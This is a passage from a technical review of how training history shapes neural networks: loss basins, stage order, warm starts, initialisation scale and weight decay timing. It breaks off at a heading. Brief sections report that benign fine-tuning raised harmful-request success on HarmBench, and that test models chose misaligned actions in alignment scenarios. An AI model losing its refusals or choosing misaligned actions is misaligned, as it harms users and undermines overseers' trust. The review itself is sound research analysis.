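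Fine-tuning is largely stable for image classifiers, as one might expect, since it starts from weights that already work. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale produced barriers of 0.00. When it started from a very early checkpoint, the barriers were closer to those of ordinary training.

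Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE, the barriers were highest when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems was also less stable after longer pretraining. An image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without it.

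Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. As support, they note that the final BERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. However, all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54% at that stage, which is close to guessing on these two-way questions. Despite its instability, the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks after fine-tuning, with 91% on QNLI against 89% and 84%. Each of these figures averages only two runs.

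Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that larger language models tolerate larger random changes to their weights. This does not necessarily contradict the result above, because they use "basin" for the region around a finished model in which its performance stays nearly the same, and they did not resume training after the disturbance. A model can tolerate random noise well even if two fine-tuning runs that start from it end on opposite sides of a barrier.

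### Basins that generalise differently

A loss barrier between two networks' weights does not by itself show that the networks behave differently. The clearest evidence that barriers can accompany differences in behaviour comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). Fine-tuning several times from one pretrained model is a branching experiment, with the branch at the end of pretraining. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that such runs all end in one basin. Juneja and colleagues tested this on language tasks, starting with the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI.

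They measured the loss barriers between all pairs of models on ordinary MNLI examples, then used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups with low barriers inside each group. The groups had nearly equal average accuracies on MNLI, 84.4% and 83.9%. On the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. All 12 models in the smaller group scored below about 16%.

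However, models in the smaller group tended to do better on HANS examples where a different shortcut fails, that of assuming a sentence implies any complete phrase within it. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a difference in strategy, with the larger group being sensitive to grammatical structure and the smaller one treating a sentence more like an unordered collection of words.

However, the reported averages and spreads imply that basin membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy across the 100 models, so most of the variation McCoy and colleagues found is between models in the same basin. Within the larger group, accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

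The pattern was also weaker elsewhere:

- On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same, there were again two groups. Their average scores on a difficult test with rearranged words were 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100, a small difference.
- On CoLA, one model out of 48 was separated from the rest by barriers. It did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences. Only the data order differed between these runs, so a new order can apparently be enough to change the basin.
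- RoBERTa, a model of the same design as BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size on MNLI but no clear groups, and it handled the word-overlap examples better.

Reordering neurons within the BERT models did not help, because the algorithm found no better order than the existing one. As explained above, this is a weak test for transformers.

Training longer did not bring the two QQP groups together. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in. This fits property D on Hebbar and Hubinger's list, stability of clusters, and suggests that checking a model midway through fine-tuning could predict its final strategy. But when Juneja and colleagues first trained only the new output layer, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network, the barriers shrank and the distinct groups disappeared.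 The loss has a single basin when only the output layer is trained, so all runs began the sensitive phase from nearly the same place.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) found the same link between barriers and behaviour in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model. It trained one adapter in English and another in a second language on the same task. When the task was judging whether one sentence implies another, or answering questions, there was no barrier between the two adapters, and the English one also worked in the other language. The connection did not hold for mathematics. Because the adapters differed in their training data and not just in seed or order, this result helps to interpret barriers but is not evidence about path dependence itself.

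### What can be credited with the outcome

Branching experiments can show when a run settles into a basin. When Frankle and colleagues reshuffled the data for the last four-fifths of training their image classifiers, the basin did not change, so any effect of random order on the basin must come from the first fifth. This result applies only to random shuffles of the same data. A long block of new data is a much larger disturbance, and it might move a run out of its basin even after the run has settled by this test.

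Much of the disagreement between two runs' predictions can arise inside a single basin. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, sharing 50 epochs of training hardly narrowed the spread between runs, even though Fort and colleagues found the basin fixed well before that point.

Before a run settles into a basin, almost any difference is enough to put it in another one. If changing only the initialisation produces a loss barrier between two runs, changing anything else at that stage would probably have produced one too, as with the single sources of randomness in the previous section.

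A nudge that changes which basin a run ends in does not show that the nudge favoured the new basin. An experimenter would need a crossed design, with each set of starting weights trained on each data order, to attribute an outcome to the starting weights. The BERT models would suit this design because their two basins are easy to tell apart. In the 100 MNLI runs, however, the output layer's starting weights and the data order varied together, so it is impossible to tell which of them put 12 models in the smaller group.

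## Experiments that change the order of training

In the branching experiments above, a new shuffle of the data stopped affecting which basin an image classifier ended up in after the first fifth of training. Developers of language models train in stages, which changes the order of training far more than a shuffle does. They usually begin with general web text, move on to more selective material, and end with examples of how the finished model should behave.

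### Shuffles and stages

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 examples of type A and 5,000 of type B. In a random shuffle, any stretch of 1,000 examples contains about 500 of each type, give or take 15, so the network trains on nearly the same mixture throughout, whichever shuffle it gets. A developer can instead present all of A and then all of B. A random shuffle would produce that order about once in 10³⁰⁰⁸ attempts, so experiments with shuffles never sample it.

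Two shuffles of the same data give the network slightly different updates, which unstable training may amplify into different predictions, but neither shuffle is much better than the other on average. Reversing two stages of training changes what the network learns from at each point, so it can shift the outcome in the same direction in every run. Averaging over many seeds separates the two effects, because differences between shuffles largely cancel and a consistent effect of stage order remains. A training procedure can therefore be very sensitive to shuffles but insensitive to stage order, or the reverse.

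If one network trains on A and then B, and another trains on B and then A, the first will usually be better at B and the second at A. Each training step lowers the loss on the current data but can raise it on earlier data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The three-weight model, for instance, perfectly fitted whichever example came last. The difference between the two networks therefore shows which stage each went through last, but not whether the earlier history matters.

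*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, were fine-tuned on the same harmless tasks in six different orders. The experiment measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Averaged over the six orders, this share rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. It rose in every order, but by different amounts. Because the sequences ended with different tasks, part of that variation may come from the last task alone.

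Forgetting also requires the stages to change the same weights. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) trained a LLaMA2-7B model on question answering and summarisation in separate stages, each with its own adapter. The model scored 70.5 on questions and 40.9 on summaries in one order, and 70.4 and 40.8 in the other. The order made practically no difference because the later stage could not overwrite the earlier one.

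When the stages share weights, an experimenter can remove the advantage of the last stage by adding a common final phase. One network trains on A, then B, then C, while the other trains on B, then A, then C. If they start from the same weights, receive identical batches during C and still differ at the end, the order of A and B must have caused the difference.

### Curricula, critical periods and warm starts

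Early experiments on training order mostly tested whether a better order could improve accuracy. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) reports on more than 25,000 image classifiers, trained on two sets of small photographs and two sets of food pictures. The experiments varied how examples were ranked by difficulty and how quickly harder ones were added to the training set. Under standard training, no curriculum helped. Presenting easy examples first did help when training time was short or when the labels contained errors. Even without a curriculum, networks tended to learn the examples in a consistent order. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether different curricula led to different predictions or internal representations.

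In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto found that poor data early in training can do lasting damage. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. A short blurred period at the start did little harm, but after a longer one the networks never reached normal accuracy, even with many further epochs on sharp pictures. A blurred period of the same length did more damage early in training than late. The researchers called this sensitive early phase a critical learning period, by analogy with animals whose vision develops poorly if they cannot see clearly when young.

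In 2020, Ash and Adams studied warm starts, in which a developer continues training an existing network when new data arrive. They trained a classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It fitted the training data as well as a network trained from scratch on the whole dataset, but it was less accurate on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second stage removed much of this difference in accuracy.

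Neither comparison with an ordinary network isolates the effect of training order. The warm-started network had extra training on half of the images, and the other classifiers had trained on blurred images, which the ordinary networks had not. Shifting a fixed-length period of blurred images to a different point in training comes closer to testing order, because it changes when the blur occurs but not how much there is.

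Later work suggests that such damage depends on the size of the network. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained simple image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on correctly labelled pictures from another set. They trained other networks only on the correctly labelled pictures. Training on these pictures was the same for both groups. It lasted until accuracy stopped improving, much longer than the random-label phase. Narrow networks that had begun with random labels ended up clearly less accurate than those that had not. The gap shrank sharply with width and almost disappeared in the widest networks.

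Harwani and Zheng also recorded which neurons responded most strongly at the end of each phase. Narrow networks reused more of these neurons in the second phase than wide networks did. A wide network may therefore learn the new task with neurons that the random labels had not shaped. This explanation rests on a correlation across widths, because the experiment did not control which neurons a network reused.

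They then tested language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model learned from English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was the same for all models and consisted mostly of English. At every size, models that started with something other than English finished with a higher loss on English text. But the models that started with English had also trained on far more of it, so the result may partly reflect quantity rather than order. Harwani and Zheng observed that each half was largely long enough for training to converge, which makes quantity a less likely explanation without ruling it out. The gap persisted in the larger models, but these also had more data to learn, so they were not as wide relative to their task as the widest image classifiers.

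### Different histories with a common ending

Mutlu's experiment with handwritten digits is a cleaner test of stage order, because both networks in a pair trained on the same data. One trained for ten epochs on the digits 0 to 4 and then ten on 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Before the training phase that both networks shared, Mutlu reset the optimiser's memory of past gradients, so that only the weights could carry over any effect of the earlier training.

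The measure of internal difference uses CKA at two layers, the second convolutional layer and the hidden layer just before the output:

representation difference = 1 − (CKA at the first of these layers + CKA at the other) / 2

The 16 pairs that came to match in accuracy did so within 10,000 common steps. When they first matched, their representation differences ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

| Experiment | Pairs | Common steps | Average representation difference | Prediction disagreement |
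|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, matched pairs | 16 | When first matched | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| Main, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Long | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits | 5 | When first matched | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| Lower learning rate, ReLU | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
| Lower learning rate, LeakyReLU | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

In the long experiment, the average difference was 0.153 after 10,000 common steps, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to establish that the difference grew (p = 0.06), but there was no sign that it shrank. In linear regression, by contrast, the order of training stops mattering once the model fits all the examples together.

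In the main experiment, the early stages had no labels in common, so the lasting difference might have come from learning half of the labels at a time. To test this, Mutlu ran a control in which one stage had all ten digits upright and the other had all ten rotated by 90 degrees. The difference was about as large as in the main experiment.

Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU tested whether neurons switched off early in training contribute to the effect. ReLU, which the main networks used, replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron whose output is zero for every input also has a gradient of zero, so it cannot recover. LeakyReLU lets a small part of each negative number through, which keeps such a neuron trainable. The replacement reduced the difference in all five pairs, although the average reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Switched-off neurons therefore explain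 at most part of the effect.

The internal difference affected accuracy slightly when labels were scarce. With 500 examples per digit, the new output layers that Mutlu trained on the frozen networks did almost equally well whichever digits the networks had learned first. With only 50, the layers trained on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 0.6 points more accurate (p = 0.03).

The evidence comes from one author, small networks and an easy task, and the long test had only five pairs. None of Mutlu's three sets of controls compares networks that share a stage order but differ in their shuffles or by a tiny change to one weight, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the stages and how much would appear between any two runs that diverged early. As a rough comparison, Summers and Dinneen's networks for the same digits disagreed on only 0.56% of inputs when every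 source of randomness varied. Mutlu's 3% looks large beside that, though the networks were different and Mutlu's may have been less accurate.

A language model can also retain information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model could not use what it had already learned about them. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, for five epochs each.

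The researchers then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the model's activations whether an alias belonged to the first group or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on aliases it had not been trained on. When the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the same kind of probe was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The difference in activations mainly reflected how recently the model had trained on a group. Retraining on an earlier group moved its activations to the "most recent" end of the scale, although longer training on a group also moved them in that direction.

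Training for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together weakened the trace but did not remove it, and the probe's accuracy was still about 63%. Most of the decline came in the first few epochs, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the trace persists because it does not interfere with the task, so training creates no pressure to remove it. They did not compare models trained in opposite orders, but the groups were otherwise similar, so swapping two of them should swap their traces. At 63%, the remaining trace reveals little about any single alias. Before the mixed phase, however, the model itself could use the information to name the training stage of new aliases with about 80% accuracy, after some extra fine-tuning.

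### Predicting and recognising order with the commutator

For two short stages, the commutator from the theory above gives a way to predict which order is better. Let E be the data on which the developer wants a low loss, and g_E the gradient of that loss. Multiplying the gap between the two endpoints by this gradient gives

loss on E after A then B − loss on E after B then A ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

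If the result is negative, A should come first.

In the three-weight model with a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss on A will be 0.010 lower after training on A and then B than after the opposite order. The actual difference is 0.007. Evaluating g_E near the end of the two steps instead of at the start, as Sweeney recommends in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, also gives a prediction of 0.007. But the prediction holds only for short training. If each stage has seven or more steps, training on B first gives the lower loss on A, because having trained on A more recently outweighs the effect that the commutator describes.

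Sweeney tested the method on language models, changing only a small part of the weights. With one step of plain gradient descent per dataset, it picked the better order in 98.1% of 480 trials on instruction following and 98.9% of 356 trials on preference data. When each stage had 20 steps and the prediction still came from the starting weights, the figures were 73.1% and 72.2%. A larger test of 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B followed the decline in more detail:

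| Steps on each dataset | Better order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

The method can also rank longer sequences. With three datasets, it found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials. Its main practical weakness is its low accuracy with AdamW, an optimiser that developers commonly use for language models. With AdamW, it was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps per dataset.

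Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a more basic limit: the commutator did not reliably predict the effect of order on new batches. When the prediction and the training used the same batches, the commutator matched the measured gap between the two orders almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.002. To test new batches, they computed the commutator from one sample of each task, trained on a second sample and measured the loss on a third. The predicted and actual differences in the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.043, compared with 0.9987 when the prediction and the training used the same sample. The predicted changes in loss were less accurate than assuming that order had no effect.

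The overall test behind this negative result was invalid by the researchers' own rules, because only 47 of the 120 combinations in the main analysis allowed a step size within the range they had fixed in advance. The prediction also failed on those 47. The negative result does not necessarily contradict Sweeney's results, because Sweeney asked only which order was better, which is easier to predict than the direction and size of the change. Accuracy above 70% after 20 steps also suggests that some information carries over beyond a single batch. Still, the close match on identical batches confirms only the mathematics of two particular steps, and does not show that the commutator reliably predicts the effect of order for two whole datasets.

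The sensitivity to order also varied widely between tasks. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the step size at which the gap between the two orders reached a tenth of the total movement of the weights. That step size ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05 across models and pairs of tasks. Within a single model, one pair of tasks could be up to 15 times as sensitive as another. A developer who finds that order hardly matters for two datasets therefore learns little about how much it would matter with a third.

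The commutator can also reveal the order of past training. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, compared two copies of a model that had trained on the same two datasets, A and B, in opposite orders, with one step on each. The task was to identify which copy had trained on A first, given both copies, the original model and the datasets. The rule was to choose copy 1 if its weights minus those of copy 2 pointed in the direction of the commutator. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this rule was right in 66 of 72 cases. With only one of the copies, it did no better than chance on three of the four models.

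In a further test, Sweeney gave both copies the same additional training on a third kind of text. The difference between the copies initially pointed the right way in 18 of 20 runs. In those 18, the median share that remained along the original direction was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen.

This rapid fading may be compatible with Mutlu's result, because the two experiments measured different things. Sweeney's copies trained for only one step on each dataset, whereas Mutlu's networks trained for more than 2,000 steps in each early stage. Sweeney also measured the difference along a single direction. The weights could stay just as far apart while the difference between them changed direction, and CKA might still detect that difference.

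### The same data early or late in pretraining

Developers who want a language model to have a particular skill or behaviour must decide when in training to introduce the relevant data. Several recent experiments varied this timing, but many of them also changed the amount of data.

The best controlled of them is by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small language models in three stages:

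1. Pretraining on about 10 billion tokens of general web text.
2. Specialised training on texts about music.
3. Fine-tuning on texts about chemistry, which tends to make the model forget the music.

Every model trained on each music text exactly once. The researchers mixed a share of these texts, from none to all, into the web text of the first stage and kept the rest for the second. They varied only this share, and repeated the experiment with 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music texts. The chemistry stage came last and used the same settings for every model.

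Before the chemistry stage, the models that had kept all the music texts for the second stage had the lowest loss on music. After it, the models with more of the music texts in the first stage had the lower loss, so the ranking depended on when the researchers measured it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. This makes sense for a developer who wants low music loss both before and after the chemistry stage, but they report that the loss after that stage fell steadily as the share of music texts in the first stage rose.

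They explain the result with a two-layer linear network. As in the diagonal networks above, a feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so one that starts at zero never grows. Mixing a little text about music into pretraining creates weak features used only for music, which the second stage can then strengthen. Chemistry texts do not activate these features, so the last stage does not change them, just as the examples in the three-weight model never changed the third weight. Without early exposure, the network can learn about music only by altering features that music shares with other subjects, and the chemistry stage overwrites those changes.

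Placing the music texts early changes when the model sees them and also spreads them thinly among web text, whereas the second stage presents them in a concentrated block.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also found an advantage for early data. Models were trained on abstract, non-linguistic data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, and then on one of three question-answering tasks. The abstract data raised the average score most when it came first, less when it came in the middle, and not at all when it came last.

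The best time to introduce safety data is less clear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals, and a tag that marked unsafe passages. Some models received these data from the start, others after 20% or 60% of training, and others never. Each model trained only on harmless text until it received the safety data.

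When the models generated text normally, those that first received the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training gave the fewest harmful answers. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the models that started at 20% were the safest. But when the researchers used a search that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe tag, the models that received the safety data from the beginning of training did best, possibly because they had the most time to learn what the tag meant.

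Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data in total, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. This is a reasonable argument that timing had some effect, but it does not show how large that effect was.

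In one comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same amount of added text, 500 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems behaving well. They added the documents either throughout roughly the last tenth of training or only in the last 1%. Their test described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Without the added documents, a model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. In tests before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adding the documents later had the larger effect.

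The pattern was less clear after all the models had the same post-training. Models trained on such documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in the last 1% of training, although the first group had about ten times as many. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the two-point gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

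Late data had the stronger immediate effect in the studies of music texts and of AI behaviour, but the music experiment also shows that this advantage can reverse after more training, so these experiments give no general rule about whether early or late data have more influence. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of the learning rate. Feng and colleagues raised the learning rate and then lowered it again for the second stage, and Tice and colleagues reset it before the last tenth of training. Moving data from one stage to another therefore changed the training settings as well as the state of the network being trained.

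## Experiments that change hyperparameters for a whole run or for part of one

Two runs that use different hyperparameters until the end may finish differently simply because their settings led toward different solutions. Hysteresis can appear only if the settings differ for a while and then match again.

Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of ½(w − 1)², so training ends at w = 1. Adding a penalty of ½w² moves the minimum of the total loss to w = 0.5, so a run that keeps the penalty ends there, whatever its starting weight. If the developer removes the penalty midway, w still ends at 1. The result depends on the current penalty but not on past ones. In the three-weight model, temporary weight decay had a lasting effect only because the data did not determine the third weight. The learning rate doesn't alter the loss function, but a higher rate makes SGD noisier and can change where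 training settles.

A test for hysteresis needs a control trained for the same total number of steps. If one run spends 1,000 steps at setting X and then 1,000 at setting Y, the control should spend 2,000 steps at Y, because a control with only 1,000 steps would have had half as much training.

The shared ending must also last longer than the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give the half-life of a running average as log(0.5)/log(r), where r is the fraction of the average kept at each step. The half-life is about 7 steps for r = 0.9, a common value for momentum, and about 690 steps for r = 0.999, a common value for Adam's average of squared gradients.

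### The scale of the starting weights

The scale of the starting weights takes effect only once, before the first training step. Two runs that differ only in this scale train under the same settings, so any difference between them at the end comes from their starting weights.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They combined 25 initialisation scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination. The largest scale was 25 times the smallest. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that declined from 0.001. They tested each network at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest. They measured memory of the initialisation by the spread, which is the average test accuracy at the best scale minus that at the worst.

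With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The spread was 26.5 percentage points, although the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser. At a batch size of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. Training for 5,000 epochs hardly changed the spread for SGD, so stopping the low-rate runs too early does not explain it.

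SGD with such a low learning rate is a deliberately poor recipe. Das and colleagues also tried a well-tuned one, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random alterations to the images. At a batch size of 128, it reached 94.2% accuracy from both the smallest and the largest scale, but they did not test it on the scales in between. At a batch size of 16, some seeds nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered, which Das and colleagues treat as a separate stability problem.

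Scale counts as a hyperparameter here, so comparing scales does not measure dependence on the random draw of weights. The ten seeds at each scale give some idea of how much the draw matters, although the seed also controlled how the data were shuffled. For low-rate SGD at a batch size of 128, test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.7 points across seeds at the scales for which the paper lists it, while changing the scale could lower accuracy by more than 26 points.

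Networks with a spread of 0.0 in accuracy can still differ. Two classifiers that each have 94.2% accuracy can disagree on up to 11.6% of images, and Das and colleagues did not measure disagreement. A training recipe can also remove the effect of scale on accuracy and still be sensitive to tiny perturbations. Kwok and colleagues found this sensitivity even with weight decay or a longer warm-up.

Batch normalisation probably explains part of the effect of scale. It rescales the signals inside the network, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the output unchanged but halves their gradient. The same learning rate changes the direction of those weights by only a quarter as much, because the gradient is half as large and the weights are twice as large. By this reasoning, a 25-fold increase in scale reduces the effective learning rate of these layers 625-fold at the start of training.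 Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights.

### Forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues explain their results with a model that has two weights, a and b, and the output abx. If the right answer is x, any pair with ab = 1 fits. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the quantity

D = a² − b²

never changes. From a start at (1, 6), where D = −35, training ends near (0.17, 5.92). The solution with the smallest weights is (1, 1), where D = 0, so the unequal start has left a permanent mark on the weights.

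Larger steps weaken this memory. Let η be the learning rate and g the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. A gradient step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. In the difference of their squares, the terms in η cancel, which leaves

new D = old D × (1 − η²g²)

D shrinks at a rate proportional to η². In SGD, the slope g differs between batches, so it stays away from zero even when its average is zero. Its variance across batches is proportional to 1/(batch size). Weight decay of strength λ shrinks D faster, multiplying it by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step. Adam scales the steps for a and b differently, so the terms in η no longer cancel and D can change in proportion to η.

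Adding up these effects over a run gives three "clocks", which measure how far each kind of forgetting has progressed:

- Noise in SGD: the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size.
- Weight decay: λ times the sum of η.
- Adam and similar optimisers: the sum of η.

The next table applies the first two formulas to some of the SGD runs, ignoring the decline of the learning rate during training. These runs used an L2 penalty, which in plain SGD has the same effect as weight decay.

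| Batch size | Starting learning rate | L2 penalty | Noise clock | Decay clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | None | 0.0007 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | None | 0.07 | 0 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | None | 4.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | None | 7.3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
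| 128 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

All these runs lasted 300 epochs, so the number of epochs cannot explain the differences between them. The clocks explain them much better. The two runs with a decay clock of 0.94 have nearly the same spread, even though their learning rates and penalties each differ tenfold. In the 5,000-epoch run at the lowest learning rate, the noise clock reaches only 0.012, which is consistent with that run's failure to forget. However, several rows come from a single seed.

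In the two-weight model, every pair with ab = 1 gives the same outputs, so D affects the weights but not the predictions. The model therefore shows how a trace of the starting weights can survive, but not why it should reduce accuracy. Adam doesn't always remove the trace. In a simulation from (1, 6) that used all the data at every step, Adam moved D only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished. With small batches, Adam brought D to 0. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about practical networks.

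### Weight decay early or late

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on or off partway through training. They trained ResNet-18 and another image classifier for 200 epochs, mainly on CIFAR-10. With weight decay throughout, ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5%. Stopping weight decay after 100 epochs gave about the same error. Starting it at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7%, although those runs had the same settings for the last 150 epochs as the runs with weight decay throughout.

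They also applied weight decay for a single window of 50 epochs and compared the results with runs that never had it:

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 |

All these networks finished without weight decay and fitted the training data, so the gain from applying weight decay early is hysteresis in test accuracy. Their weights kept changing after the decay stopped, so the networks were not stuck. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that there is a critical period early in training when weight decay steers the network towards a region of good solutions, and that it matters little which of those solutions the network reaches.

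But the early window also contained much more weight decay. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength, and the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, reaching 22% of its initial value by epoch 50. Epochs 0 to 50 therefore contained 4.6 times as much decay as epochs 50 to 100. A run that started weight decay at epoch 50 and kept it to the end had 22% of the full amount. Stopping at epoch 100 removed 5% of it, which makes it less surprising that this did no harm.

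Golatkar and colleagues found the same pattern with a learning rate that fell tenfold every 60 epochs, but this schedule also weakens weight decay late in training. They also tried a constant learning rate, which would have separated the effect of weight decay's timing from that of its amount. Test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules, and they called the result inconclusive.

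Two of their findings suggest that the amount of weight decay does not fully explain the results. Some networks with a later window ended with smaller weights than those with the earliest window, but generalised worse. A 50-epoch window of data augmentation also helped about equally at any point in training, so the low learning rate did not prevent late changes from having an effect. The experiment shows a lasting benefit from early weight decay, but not how much of that benefit an equal amount of late decay would provide.

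### A high learning rate at the start

Developers routinely start with a high learning rate and lower it later. This can work better in the long run than using a low rate throughout. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, compared initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The network that started at 0.01 was more accurate until epoch 60, when the learning rate dropped in both runs. After that, the network that started at 0.1 overtook it.

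They explain this by the order in which a network learns different patterns. In their theoretical setting, some patterns are easy to fit roughly, but they are noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn them well. Other patterns come in only a few versions, which a network can memorise from few examples, but fitting them requires precise weights. Of the training examples, 20% contain only the noisy kind, 20% only the memorisable kind, and 60% both.

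A high learning rate creates too much noise for the network to memorise precise patterns, so it first learns the noisy patterns, which appear in 80% of the examples, and memorises the precise ones once the rate falls. A network that starts with a low rate memorises the precise patterns first. It then has a low loss on the 60% of examples that contain both kinds, so these provide almost no gradient for learning the noisy patterns, and only the 20% that contain noisy patterns alone remain useful for that. Li, Wei and Ma prove that a two-layer network generalises worse when it starts with the low rate, even though both networks finish at the same rate. The proof depends on the network having more than one solution. They note that if the loss had a single lowest point, the events during training would not affect the final result.

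To test this in a real classifier, they added a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. About 64% of the training images showed both an object and a patch, 16% only a patch, and 20% only an object. A network with a low learning rate learned the patch quickly and then reached 70% accuracy on images without one, compared with about 83% for a network trained on the original images. A network with a high initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate fell at epoch 30.

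Adding noise can also produce this effect at a low learning rate. In a separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adding noise to the activations of a network trained at a low rate, and reducing that noise over time, raised validation accuracy by 4.72%. The benefit of a high learning rate may therefore come from the noise it adds early in training.

In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) challenged the belief that good generalisation requires a high learning rate at the start. They conjectured that the functions computed by networks with normalisation layers settle into an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). The same product appears in the decay clock.

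If the conjecture holds, an early setting should stop mattering once the final settings have been in force for long enough, but this can take longer than a normal run. At epoch 50 of the weight decay experiment, for example, reaching equilibrium would take 4.6 times as many steps as at the start, and even more as the learning rate kept falling. A critical period could then appear only because the run ended before late weight decay had time to work. This cannot be the full explanation, because Golatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks without batch normalisation, which the conjecture does not cover.

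### Returning to the same setting

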